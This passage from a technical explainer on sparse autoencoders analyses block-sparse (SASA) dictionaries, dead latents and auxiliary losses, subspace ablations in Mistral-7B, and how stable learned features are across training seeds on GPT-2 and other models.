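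The map's column space is the feature subspace, so the theorem identifies the whole subspace and leaves only the block's index arbitrary. If the block has exactly dᵢ latents, its decoder columns also span the subspace. A wider block could have extra columns that point outside it.

### Why one block beats two

The proof tracks how the gate divides the inputs among the blocks. For block k, let Mₖ be the average of hhᵀ over all inputs, with zero in place of hhᵀ for inputs that go to other blocks. The value vᵀMₖv measures how much of the data's mean square along a direction v reaches block k. Whatever the division, these matrices add up to the second-moment matrix of the whole sphere,

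Σₖ Mₖ = (t²/dᵢ)P

so no Mₖ has an eigenvalue above t²/dᵢ.

This limits how much reconstruction a given penalty can buy. The trace of WₖMₖ is the average inner product between input and reconstruction on block k, and it is at most ‖Wₖ‖∗ times the largest eigenvalue of Mₖ. Adding up the blocks gives

λ Σₖ ‖Wₖ‖∗ ≥ (λdᵢ/t²) · average of hᵀĥ

Now put the right-hand side into the loss in place of the penalty and complete the square. With c = 1 − λdᵢ/(2t²), the result is

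loss ≥ average of ‖ĥ − ch‖² + t²(1 − c²)

The loss therefore can't fall below t²(1 − c²), and a single block with W = cP reaches this value. In the circle example, this minimum is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19.

Suppose instead that two blocks each receive a positive share of the sphere. A region with positive area isn't contained in any lower-dimensional subspace, so each block receives some of the mean square in every direction. Neither block then has the full t²/dᵢ in any direction, so the inequality for the penalty is strict and the loss is higher than the bound.

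For example, suppose one block takes the points of the circle within 45° of the horizontal axis, on both sides, and the other takes the rest. The largest eigenvalue of each Mₖ is then about 0.41 instead of 0.5. With the best maps for this division, the total loss is about 0.33. SASA's loss counts each block map once, however many inputs use it, and here it counts two maps that cover the same plane.

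The lower bound also determines W. Reaching it requires the reconstruction to equal ch on the sphere, so W must act as cP inside the subspace. W must also send perpendicular inputs to zero, because any response to them would raise the nuclear norm above its minimum without any benefit on this data.

This argument depends on the nuclear norm penalty. With λ = 0, both blocks could use W = P and reconstruct the circle perfectly, with the same loss as one block. Selecting whole blocks allows a compact representation, but in the theorem the penalty is needed to make it the only optimum.

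### What the theorem leaves open

With several active features, the gate has to choose the right blocks. Suppose training has already found the true subspaces, and each encoder block measures the length of the projection of h onto one of them. Let the s active features have lengths between t₁ and t₂, with overlaps of at most μ. The other features can shorten an active feature's projection by at most (s − 1)μt₂, and they can give an inactive block a length of at most sμt₂. The gate is therefore certain to choose correctly if

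t₁ > (2s − 1)μt₂

When all features have the same length, this reduces to the condition s < ½(1 + 1/μ) from the generative model. With three active features and μ = 0.1, the weakest must be more than half as long as the strongest. Block orthogonal matching pursuit avoids this limit on relative length by removing strong features before selecting weak ones. SASA compares all blocks only once, so the limit still applies to it.

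Even with equal lengths, the condition can fail on trained models. In a SASA for GPT-2 with ten active blocks, Dalili and Mahdavi found that 0.16% of pairs among the 500 most active blocks overlapped by more than 0.5. At μ = 0.5, the condition allows only one active feature. This removes the guarantee, though the gate may still choose correctly, since the condition covers the worst case. Dalili and Mahdavi list learned gating of noisy, overlapping features as future work.

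The preference for few blocks may also merge features that should stay separate. Suppose the data contain two single-direction features of length 1, 60° apart, each active alone on half of the inputs. With λ = 0.1, two separate blocks have a loss of 0.190. A single block with at least two latents can span both features and has a loss of 0.187, so the objective favours merging them. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes a single feature.

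Real SASA blocks combine related concepts. One GPT-2 block responds to weekdays, months, years and seasons, and one in Mistral-7B responds to cities, countries and continents. Each could represent one broad feature or several merged ones. The theorem also requires r to be at least dᵢ, which may not hold for such broad concepts. Capturing 90% of the variance in GPT-2 activations took 14 dimensions for temporal terms and 33 for geographical terms, but each block had only six latents.

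Real features also vary more along some directions than others, and most occur rarely. If the mean squares along the two axes of a plane are 0.96 and 0.04, a penalty of 0.1 removes the weaker axis, and the block recovers only a line. If a feature occurs on a fraction p of inputs, its mean squares are multiplied by p, but the penalty on its block stays the same. In the circle example, a feature that occurs on a fifth of inputs has W = 0.5P, and one that occurs on a tenth has W = 0.

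The theorem also doesn't guarantee that gradient descent reaches the global minimum. For a fixed division of the inputs, each block resembles the linear autoencoder with weight decay, which has no poor local minima. But the division changes as the encoder learns, and blocks can go dead as single latents can. Dalili and Mahdavi therefore add an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. They also normalise the inputs and keep every decoder column at length one, which the theorem doesn't assume.

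Their synthetic experiments suggest that training can work even when the theorem's assumptions don't hold. On the data with 256 known features, four of them active at a time, SASA with blocks of 16 latents needed an average of 1.0 to 1.2 blocks to span a feature. With half as many active latents, blocks of eight explained 83.0% of the variance in 16-dimensional features, compared with 47.1% for TopK. For 12-dimensional features, TopK explained more of the variance, 94.3% compared with 84.1% for SASA.

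This experiment used λ = 0, so the nuclear norm can't explain the low block counts. The layout may explain some of them, because 4,096 latents in blocks of 16 make exactly 256 blocks, one for each feature, which leaves no spare blocks for splitting a feature. The tests on a single circle, sphere and helix are more informative because SASA had 64 blocks of four latents available, and one block responded across each whole shape.

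### How many samples a block needs

Dalili and Mahdavi also argue that SASA needs less data than a standard SAE. This would save a lot of computing time, because collecting the activations for a million tokens on Mistral-7B took about 197 seconds, while the SAE's forward and backward passes took about 8.

If one block holds the whole feature, finding its subspace amounts to finding the top dᵢ principal directions of the data. With n uniform samples from the sphere, every point of the feature lies within ε of the estimated subspace with probability at least 1 − δ if

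n ≥ 128 dᵢ² (t/ε)² log(2d/δ)

The proof bounds the difference between the second-moment matrices of the sample and the full sphere. The Davis–Kahan theorem then limits how far the principal subspace can turn. This limit depends on the gap between the feature's eigenvalues, t²/dᵢ, and the zero eigenvalues outside its subspace. The gap narrows as dᵢ grows, which accounts for the factor dᵢ².

The comparison is with a standard SAE that uses one latent per input and covers the feature with N lines. Every latent has to receive at least one sample, much as a collector of picture cards has to find each card at least once. For this to happen with probability 1 − δ, the SAE needs at least

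(N − 1) log(N(1 − δ)/δ)

samples. N grows exponentially with dᵢ, so this requirement eventually overtakes the first one.

For a circle in 768 dimensions, at 10% error and 95% confidence, the first formula gives about 529,000 samples. The second, using the 16 lines counted earlier, gives about 86. The table extends the calculation to larger features, using an area-based lower bound on the number of lines needed to cover the sphere.

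| Dimension of the feature | Samples sufficient for the subspace | Lines needed, at least | Samples necessary to reach every line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 529,000 | 16 | 86 |
| 4 | 2.1 million | 2,300 | 25,000 |
| 6 | 4.8 million | 290,000 | 4.6 million |
| 8 | 8.5 million | 34 million | 690 million |

The block's sample size is smaller than the SAE's only from seven dimensions up, and the two aren't directly comparable. The block's is enough to estimate the subspace, though far fewer samples might do. The SAE's is a minimum of one sample per latent, which is hardly enough to train it.

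For the noiseless data in the theorem, the first bound is extremely loose. Two points on a circle determine its plane exactly unless they lie on the same line through the centre, so two samples are almost always enough. The bound would be more informative if the data had noise and the gate had to learn which samples belong to which feature. The exponential scaling also disappears if the standard SAE can activate dᵢ latents per feature, as explained earlier.

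SASA matched published SAEs with about half the training tokens and half the dictionary size. On Mistral-7B, it explained 98.6% of the variance after 500 million tokens, compared with 96.7% for a published SAE after a billion. On GPT-2, it explained 98.8% after 150 million tokens, compared with 99.1% for a published SAE after 300 million. The published SAEs were ReLU models, so the architecture changed along with the amount of data. Testing whether blocks reduce the number of samples needed would require training both types on several amounts of data.

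### The comparison on GPT-2

In a more closely matched experiment, each model had 24,576 decoder columns and was trained on 300 million tokens of GPT-2 activations, although SASA's training used normalised inputs and a learning rate that rose gradually at the start. Dalili and Mahdavi measured feature absorption with Chanin and colleagues' first-letter benchmark, then extended it to ten concept families with 4 to 16 members each.

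For each family, they trained a linear classifier to recognise its members from GPT-2's activations and chose the units that best identified the family. The absorption score measures how much of the classifier's signal comes from other units when the chosen ones don't supply enough of it. A unit was one latent in a standard SAE and a whole block in SASA, except in the first-letter test, where it was one latent in both. The table shows mean absorption, and lower is better.

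| Test | Model | 60 active latents | 120 active latents | 240 active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept families | SASA | 5.5% | 23.9% | 45.7% |
| Concept families | Best standard SAE | 32.0% | 46.4% | 54.3% |
| First letters | SASA | 10.7% | 11.3% | 21.5% |
| First letters | Best standard SAE | 9.1% | 21.7% | 23.1% |

At 120 active latents, SASA roughly halves absorption on both tests. Its advantage is larger and more consistent on the family test, but part of that may come from counting six latents as one unit. In a smaller dictionary, also with 120 active latents, family absorption was 51.4% for blocks of two latents, 25.5% for blocks of six and 5.1% for blocks of eight. The standard SAEs scored between 49.7% and 52.2%, so blocks of two were no better. First-letter absorption stayed between 12% and 15% at all block sizes. Wider blocks may keep families together, or they may just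 leave fewer other units to absorb anything.

Another test avoids this problem by limiting both models to the same number of latents. The task was to identify which member of a family was present, such as which of several related words. A classifier used either one SASA block of six latents or up to six latents from a standard SAE. It was right 86.2% of the time with SASA and 68.9% with the best standard SAE. With 24 latents, the gap was smaller, at 94.8% for SASA and 86.7% for the standard SAE. A standard SAE therefore contains much of the same information but spreads it over more latents.

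SASA is more compact than standard SAEs but reconstructs activations less accurately. The cross-entropy score measures how well GPT-2 still predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. The original scores 100%, and a vector of zeros scores 0%. At 120 active latents, SASA scored 98.7% and the best standard SAE 99.7%, so SASA's shortfall from 100% was about four times as large. A likely reason is that SASA must choose its latents in 20 blocks of six, while a standard SAE can choose any 120. Among the standard SAEs, Matryoshka had the lowest family absorption and BatchTopK the best reconstruction.

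To check whether the language model uses a learned subspace, Dalili and Mahdavi intervened on Mistral-7B. Each prompt gave a sentence that mentions a month, then repeated it up to the point where the month comes next. Without intervention, the model gave month names a total probability of 86.1% at that point. Removing the month block's eight-dimensional subspace at the first mention lowered this to 40.9%, while removing the next-best month block's subspace left it at 85.9%. The first block holds much of what the model uses to repeat the month. The remaining 40.9% could come from directions outside the block, or from information that earlier layers had passed to other words.

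## What happens to unused capacity

Nobody knows how many true features a layer has or how many dimensions each one takes, so researchers usually build dictionaries larger than they expect to need. For example, SASA gives every feature in Mistral-7B a block of eight latents, although the ring formed by the months spans only two dimensions. The loss often leaves the extra capacity undetermined, and anyone who reads or edits a model through the dictionary can mistake it for part of a feature.

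### Spare columns within a block

Suppose a feature varies in a plane with perpendicular unit vectors v₁ and v₂, and its block has three latents. One possible block is

D = [v₁, v₂, w],  E = [v₁ᵀ; v₂ᵀ; 0]

where semicolons separate the rows of E and w is any vector outside the plane. Because the third encoder row is zero, the third latent's activation is always zero, and w never enters the reconstruction:

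W = DE = v₁v₁ᵀ + v₂v₂ᵀ + w·0 = P

The block map has rank 2 and spans the right plane, but the decoder columns span three dimensions. Changing w affects neither the reconstruction error nor the nuclear norm of W, and the gate doesn't use the decoder at all. (Multiplying the first two columns by 0.9 gives W = 0.9P, the optimum in the earlier circle example.)

This is why the recovery theorem determines the span of D only when r = dᵢ, although it always determines the span of W. When r is larger, the decoder can span up to r − dᵢ extra dimensions, which is six for a plane in a block of eight latents.

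The surplus can also be in the encoder. If the third decoder column is zero and the third encoder row is some vector uᵀ, then W is again P and the decoder spans the right plane. But the gate measures the length of the whole code, which now includes uᵀh. On an input with several features, the gate could select the block because of a component outside the plane, which the block doesn't reconstruct. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only one feature.

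Weight decay would shrink w to zero, since a longer w raises the penalty without changing W. But Dalili and Mahdavi train without weight decay and rescale every decoder column to length one. This doesn't restrict the possible block maps, because rescaling the matching encoder row can offset the change in a column's length. It does prevent a spare column from shrinking to zero, so the column always has a direction. While its encoder row is zero, neither the reconstruction error nor the nuclear norm gives the column a gradient, so its direction doesn't change.

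In practice, encoder rows are unlikely to reach exactly zero, because a spare latent can lower the loss by reconstructing something else that tends to accompany the feature. Dalili and Mahdavi tested this on synthetic data by assigning a block of ten latents to each feature, which had one to eight dimensions. They measured each block map's effective rank, here the number of singular values needed to account for 90% of the sum of their squares. For one-dimensional features, it was 7.1 without the nuclear norm penalty and 4.2 with it. The penalty removed about half of the surplus directions, while explained variance fell from 98.3% to 97.2%. The remaining directions contributed to the block map, so the span of a trained W can also be larger than the feature subspace.

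### Removing the month block from Mistral-7B

The difference between the two spans matters when someone edits a model's activations. In the Mistral-7B experiment described earlier, Dalili and Mahdavi removed everything in the span of all eight decoder columns:

h → (I − P_D)h

Here h is the normalised activation at the first mention of the month, and P_D projects onto the span of the block's decoder. They did the same for weekdays, with prompts such as "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". Sixteen sentence templates gave 192 prompts for months and 112 for weekdays. The table shows the total probability the model then gave to month or weekday names.

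| Removed from the activation | Months | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| Subspace of the selected block | 40.9% | 45.2% |
| Subspace of the next-best block for the same concept | 85.9% | 88.1% |
| Subspace of the other concept's block | 84.7% | 88.9% |
| Random eight-dimensional subspace | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| Random vector as long as the part removed with the selected block | 86.2% | 89.7% |

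The random subspace is a weak control. Eight random directions out of 4,096 hold only about 0.2% of an activation's squared length, so removing them barely changes the activation. The random vector in the last row is a better control because it changes the activation as much as removing the block's subspace does, yet it has almost no effect. The effect of removing the block's subspace therefore comes from the particular directions it spans.

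The experiment doesn't show which of the eight columns matter, because it always removes all of them together. If the month ring needs two dimensions, the drop could come from those two, from the other six or from both. The random controls can't distinguish these cases, because the six spare columns were trained and might have learned something else that accompanies month names, such as the presence of a date.

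A more specific test would remove only the span of the block map W, by projecting out its left singular vectors with large singular values. In the three-latent example, let v₁ = (1, 0, 0), v₂ = (0, 1, 0) and w = (0, 0, 1), and take the activation (3, 1, 5). Removing the span of the decoder leaves (0, 0, 0), while removing the span of W leaves (0, 0, 5). If the model uses the third coordinate for grammar, only removing the decoder's span damages grammar. If removing only the span of W lowered the probability of month names as much as removing the decoder's span, the spare columns could not be responsible for the drop.

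This test needs a cutoff for small singular values. Suppose the third encoder row is 0.01wᵀ instead of zero. W then has singular values 1, 1 and 0.01, and strictly speaking it spans the same three dimensions as D. Whenever W has full rank r, the two spans are identical, and so are the two edits. Singular values also don't reflect how much the inputs vary along each direction. Dalili and Mahdavi measured the overlap between GPT-2 blocks using the main directions of each block's actual outputs, and one could remove the same kind of directions from Mistral-7B instead.

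In a second experiment, they added a vector instead of removing a subspace, which largely avoids the problem. They averaged the month block's output over month names and added the result to the activation of an unrelated noun, in prompts of the same form. Each output is W times an activation, so the average lies in the span of W, and a column with a zero encoder row can't contribute to it. Adding twice this vector raised the probability of month names from 5.6% to 78.7%. The same procedure for weekdays raised the probability of weekday names from 5.0% to 80.1%. Control vectors of the same length gave at most 11.3%. A direction within the span of the block map is therefore enough to make the model predict a month. But this tests only one average direction, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the rest of the subspace.

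### Blocks that are never selected

SASA may also have more blocks than there are features. A block that the gate never selects adds nothing to the reconstruction, but the loss still includes its penalty, λ‖Wₖ‖∗. If we set its encoder Eₖ to zero, its codes have length zero. The gate still never selects it, and the other blocks receive the same inputs as before. The loss falls by λ‖Wₖ‖∗, so Wₖ must be zero at the optimum.

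Only the product DₖEₖ has to be zero. If the decoder columns can have any length, the decoder can be zero while the encoder is not, provided that the block's codes stay too short for the gate to select it. If the columns must have length one, the decoder can't be zero. If they are also linearly independent, the encoder must be zero for DₖEₖ to be zero. If two columns are identical, both matrices can be nonzero. For example, D = [u, u] and E = [vᵀ; −vᵀ] give uvᵀ − uvᵀ = 0.

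The decoder directions of an unused block are therefore not evidence of a feature, so it makes sense to check the size of Wₖ before interpreting them. Without the penalty, even Wₖ is arbitrary for a block that the gate never selects.

A block map can be zero because no features were left to learn or because the penalty was too high for a rare feature. In the circle example, the penalty gave W = 0 for a feature that occurred on a tenth of inputs.

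### Dead latents and the auxiliary loss

In an ordinary SAE, dead latents are the most visible unused capacity. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it hasn't activated for 10 million tokens. They found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. One way to revive dead latents is resampling, which periodically resets them to point towards inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly (*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026).

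Gao and colleagues instead add an auxiliary loss, AuxK, that trains dead latents on the error left by the active ones:

e = h − ĥ,  loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

The vector ê is a reconstruction of e that uses only dead latents, typically the 512 that respond most strongly to the input, and α is typically 1/32. This adds about 10% to the compute needed for training. Gao and colleagues also start training with each encoder vector parallel to its decoder direction. With both measures, only 7% of the latents in their 16-million-latent SAE were dead.

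The results of *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) suggest that latents can die even when the SAE still has features to learn. Without an auxiliary loss, standard SAEs for Gemma-2-2B had 54% to 69% dead latents after 50 million tokens. An encoder that scores latents by cosine similarity left at most 0.1% dead and explained more of the variance, so many of the dead latents in the standard SAEs could have improved the reconstruction. The cosine encoder helped less for Qwen3-8B, where 28% to 72% of latents still died, compared with 61% to 83% for the standard encoder. With the auxiliary loss, almost no latents died with either encoder, and the difference in reconstruction nearly disappeared.

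The auxiliary loss doesn't always prevent dead latents. On synthetic data with known features, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found that the number of dead latents rose when SAEs could use only about 15 latents per input, especially in Matryoshka SAEs. Many of these latents still activated occasionally, but too rarely to count as alive. *SynthSAEBench* interprets this as a sign that training had settled in poor local minima.

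A latent that works correctly can also be labeled dead if the waiting period is too short for how rarely its feature occurs. In SASA's training on GPT-2, a latent counts as dead after 100 steps of 4,096 tokens without activity. A block for a feature that occurs once in a million tokens would be inactive throughout such a period about two times in three. The auxiliary loss could then train a correct block on unrelated errors.

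SASA's auxiliary loss also picks single latents, not whole blocks. On a given input, it might train two latents of a dead block but not the others, so the latents of one block could learn unrelated parts of the error. This loss also works against the nuclear norm penalty, which pushes the maps of unselected blocks towards zero. A trained SASA may therefore have unused blocks whose maps aren't zero, which the derivation above doesn't account for because it leaves out this loss.

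### What revived latents can learn

Reconstruction error can remain even when the dictionary contains every true feature. Suppose an SAE can activate only one latent per input and has a latent for each of two perpendicular features, v₁ and v₂, plus a third latent that is dead. When both features are present with coefficient 1, the SAE can reconstruct only one of them, say v₁, and the error is v₂. The auxiliary loss then turns the dead latent towards v₂, although v₂ already has a latent.

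The revived copy can lower the loss by turning towards v₁. If it turns by an angle θ, its activation on inputs with both features becomes cos θ + sin θ. The other two latents reach only 1, so TopK selects the turned copy, and the squared error falls from 1 to 1 − sin 2θ. At 45° the error is zero, and the latent points along the sum of the two features. The original latents still reconstruct inputs that contain only one feature, so the SAE's overall loss is lower, but it now has three directions for two features.

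An L1 penalty can have a similar effect even without a tight limit on active latents. It makes activations too small, which leaves reconstruction error along features the SAE has already learned, and the auxiliary loss can train dead latents to copy those features. The copies may not keep their directions either, because Dalili and Mahdavi show that rotating a duplicated basis direction can lower the loss.

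Part of the error may not come from features. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for how the error falls as SAEs grow, and the fit improved substantially when they allowed for some error that never goes away. They suggest unstructured noise in the activations as a possible cause. The auxiliary loss trains dead latents on this part of the error too.

A low share of dead latents is a sign of efficient training, but it doesn't show that each latent has found a feature. Another check is whether a latent reappears when training starts from a different random seed. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with an auxiliary loss and decoder columns of length one. About 10% of latents reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs, and switching many of them off had little effect on reconstruction. Surplus latents revived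 by the auxiliary loss might well behave this way, but the experiment doesn't show that the unstable latents are revived ones. Noise alone doesn't seem to explain the unstable latents either, because those from different runs lie in similar subspaces.

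## What separately trained dictionaries have in common

A language model's true features are unknown, so researchers mainly test a dictionary by training the SAE again and checking whether the same directions reappear. They keep the language model, the data and the settings fixed and change only the random seed, which sets the SAE's initial weights. A direction that appears with one seed but not with others depends partly on chance.

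### Matching two dictionaries

Latents have no natural order, so they must be paired before two dictionaries can be compared. The simplest method matches each latent in the first SAE to the latent in the second whose decoder direction has the highest cosine similarity with its own. Several latents can then have the same partner. To avoid this, the Hungarian algorithm can be used to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity.

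Suppose one SAE has directions at 0° and 10° in a plane, and another has directions at 5° and 90°. The simple rule matches both directions in the first SAE to the one at 5°, with an average cosine of 0.996. One-to-one assignment must pair the direction at 10° with the one at 90°, which lowers the average to 0.585. The choice of rule matters less on real SAEs. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried both rules on GPT-2, the two sets of matched latents were about 98% the same.

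A match usually means a cosine of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 46°), the threshold that Peng and colleagues used. Such matches rarely occur by chance in the full space, but they often do within a small subspace. Suppose an SAE represents a plane with four latents, one for each sign of two perpendicular axes. If another run rotates those axes by any angle, every latent still has a partner within 45°, or a cosine of at least 0.707. All four latents count as matched, although their directions are arbitrary. After a random rotation of a three-dimensional subspace, about 90% of such latents would still match, compared with 75% in four dimensions and 29% in eight. Matches at 0.7 therefore can't establish that the directions inside a small feature subspace are identifiable.

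### How much two runs share

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on activations from the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. Both SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Paulo and Belrose then matched the latents of the two SAEs one to one, once by encoder vector and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

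Paulo and Belrose found that two separately trained SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. The cosine similarities between paired latents formed two clusters, one of close matches and one of pairs with little similarity. They then trained seven more SAEs and found that about 35% of an average SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 58% chance of going unmatched in each comparison, only about 1% would go unmatched in all eight. So latents differ widely in how reliably they reappear, and some hardly ever do.

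The overlap also depends on how the SAEs are trained. It fell when Paulo and Belrose used more latents or let more of them be active, and rose with longer training. On Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents shared 30% of their latents. On GPT-2, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to the loss having many local optima. Their experiment doesn't distinguish this from two other explanations. Many dictionaries might be equally good, or the SAEs might be too small to represent every feature, so that each run finds a different selection. Some unmatched latents look meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1, but its alignment with its partner in the other run was only 0.10. The other run may have missed a real feature.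 However, larger dictionaries agreed less, so a shortage of latents is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Building the dictionary from data points

One remedy is to restrict where decoder directions can point. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, require each direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to one. Because averaging over every activation would be too expensive, they first summarise the data by 32,000 cluster centres, the rows of a matrix C. The dictionary, with one direction per row, is

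D = WC + Λ

where each row of W holds the weights for one direction. The term Λ allows a small departure from the averages, and without it reconstruction suffers.

Fel and colleagues pair the features of separately trained dictionaries one to one and measure stability as the average cosine similarity of the pairs. On the image model DINOv2, stability was 0.54 for a TopK SAE and 0.93 for the archetypal version, although both explained almost the same share of the variance (89.5% and 89.3%).

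Part of this gain may come from the starting point. In the published pseudocode, the cluster centres stay fixed and each decoder direction starts at one of them, so runs that use the same centres begin with the same dictionary, whatever the seed. The constraint can also exclude true features. Suppose three perpendicular features always occur in pairs, with coefficients between 1 and 2. By the argument with crossing planes, sparsity determines all three directions. But in every activation, the weaker feature is at least half as strong as the other, so no average of activations comes closer than about 19° to a true direction. Every run could therefore learn the same wrong directions. The departure term Λ can correct this if it is large enough.

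Besides agreement, Fel and colleagues tested how well SAE latents detect known objects. They pasted four objects into each image, gave the SAE one latent per object type, and measured the accuracy of the best latent for each type. On DINOv2, accuracy was 94% to 95% for archetypal SAEs and 81% for TopK. With 20 object types, always answering "absent" would be right 80% of the time, so TopK barely beat that baseline and the archetypal improvement is substantial. The archetypal directions were also closer to the directions that image classifiers use for their classes, but class directions may resemble averages of activations, which would favour archetypal SAEs. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried archetypal SAEs on text, they couldn't get competitive reconstruction.

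### How often each latent returns

Gerasimov and colleagues estimated each latent's probability of returning in another run. They trained the 96 TopK SAEs mentioned earlier on layer 7 of GPT-2, each on a billion tokens in the same order. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active per token. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent's own. They called a latent stable if it returned in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it returned in at most 5%.

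By this definition, 52.2% of latents were stable, 9.8% were unstable, and the remaining 38% were in between. The average latent reappeared in about three quarters of the runs. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 42% from Paulo and Belrose, who used a different model and also required the encoder vectors to match. A stable latent need not have the same direction in every run, because two partners that each lie 45° from it can be perpendicular to each other.

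The type of SAE makes a large difference:

| SAE type | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
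| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

At similar sparsity, SAEs with an L1 penalty are far more stable than TopK SAEs but reconstruct worse. Their poorer reconstruction doesn't fully account for their stability. The L1 SAE with 91 active latents explains nearly the same variance as the TopK SAE with 32, yet it has far fewer unstable latents.

The earlier example of data on a single line suggests a reason. Each TopK run can settle on a different tilted pair of directions, while an L1 penalty favours the true one. The rise in instability from 32 to 80 active latents fits this explanation, since allowing more active latents leaves more to spare. Nelson and colleagues also made TopK dictionaries agree better by allowing negative activations.

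Instability also varies across models and layers. In TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents, the share of unstable latents fell from 21.9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 to 3.1% at layer 10. In Gemma-2-2B, it was 4.2% at layer 7 and 0.5% at layer 18. The highest share, 46.8%, came from an SAE with 65,536 latents at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

### Whether more training helps

Gerasimov and colleagues varied the amount of training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share in the main setting fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%. The stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly. Too little training therefore can't explain all the disagreement.

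*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) studied the early part of this curve by comparing SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million, using the criterion from Paulo and Belrose. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the proportion of latents shared with the reference rose from 2.2% at 5 million tokens to 16.9% at 25 million and 28.9% at 50 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference almost from the start, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the dictionary has settled.

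This rise may come from longer training rather than more varied data. Ghosh and colleagues report that they fixed the number of training steps, but also that they used each activation only once. With batches of 2,048, 5 million tokens are enough for about 2,400 steps and 500 million for about 244,000, so the smaller runs may have trained for fewer steps. The SAEs also seem to have started from the same weights. In two of the three matched pairs they describe, the latent has the same number in both SAEs (2782 and 1507), which would be very unlikely if the runs were independent. SAEs with different seeds would probably agree less.

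Ghosh and colleagues also prove that an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data will eventually have the same features as one trained on all of it. The theorem assumes that training approaches the optimum and that every optimum has the same features up to reordering. The second assumption is identifiability, so the theorem can't be evidence for it.

### What stable latents contribute

Unstable latents are active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To compensate, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Explained variance still fell clearly when they removed the stable latents but barely changed when they removed the unstable ones. When they fed the altered reconstructions back into GPT-2, its next-word predictions became much worse without the stable latents and only slightly worse without the unstable ones.

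Automatic explanations of the two groups also differ. Among latents with reasonably accurate explanations, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of explanations for unstable latents and 11.3% for stable ones. For "phrase", the shares were 4.1% and 32.0%. A typical unstable latent responded to words starting with "Tor", while a typical stable one responded to reflexive pronouns. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 correctly classified 88% of a balanced set of 100 latents as stable or unstable.

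A small average effect doesn't make a latent spurious, because a true feature that matters in only a few texts would also have a small average effect. Gerasimov and colleagues found some evidence that unstable directions are useful. They pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 directions most likely to reappear in separately trained SAEs. After a further 2 million tokens of training, the new dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and contained far fewer unstable latents. During that training, however, some of its directions became less reproducible, presumably because the change reduced reconstruction error.

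### Agreement and truth

The strongest evidence that stability reflects something in the language model is a control experiment in which Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same kind of SAE on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few latents were stable over a wide range of matching thresholds. Explanations of these latents could still score well, as Heap and colleagues had found for Pythia. Cross-seed stability therefore distinguishes a trained network from a random one in a case where explanation scores can fail to.

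In their ICML abstract, Gerasimov and colleagues recommend stability as a "practical faithfulness filter and null check". The control supports using it as a null check, a test of whether a result could have come from an untrained network. It doesn't justify using stability as a filter, which would mean trusting individual latents because they are stable. For example, absorption lowers the L1 loss, so every run that reaches the optimum would learn the same merged direction. Shared errors like this could partly explain the high stability of L1 SAEs.

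Two small SAEs may disagree because they find different selections of true features, so disagreement doesn't prove error. They may also give competing descriptions of the same part of an activation. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the subspaces that latents span, not just single latents.

### Do unstable latents share a subspace?

Gerasimov and colleagues propose that unstable latents from different runs are often different bases for the same region of activation space. They first measured how many dimensions each group of decoder directions fills, using a version of effective rank based on the entropy of the singular values. This effective rank equals n when n singular values are equal and the rest are zero. They divided it by 768, the dimension of GPT-2's activations, and compared groups with the same number of latents.

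| Latents that returned in | Effective rank / 768 | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1% of other runs | 0.587 | 451 |
| At most 5% | 0.649 | 498 |
| At least 95% | 0.808 | 621 |
| At least 99% | 0.804 | 617 |

Unstable latents fill fewer dimensions than stable ones, but they still fill 450 to 500, which is most of the space and far more than the two-dimensional plane of the months. Each SAE also has about 1,600 unstable latents, more than three times the number of dimensions they fill, so they can't be a rotated basis in the strict sense.

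To test whether the same subspace appears in different runs, Gerasimov and colleagues took the r leading singular vectors of one run's unstable directions and measured what fraction of the squared length of another run's unstable directions lay in their span. This fraction was close to the fraction captured by the r leading singular vectors of the other run's own unstable directions.

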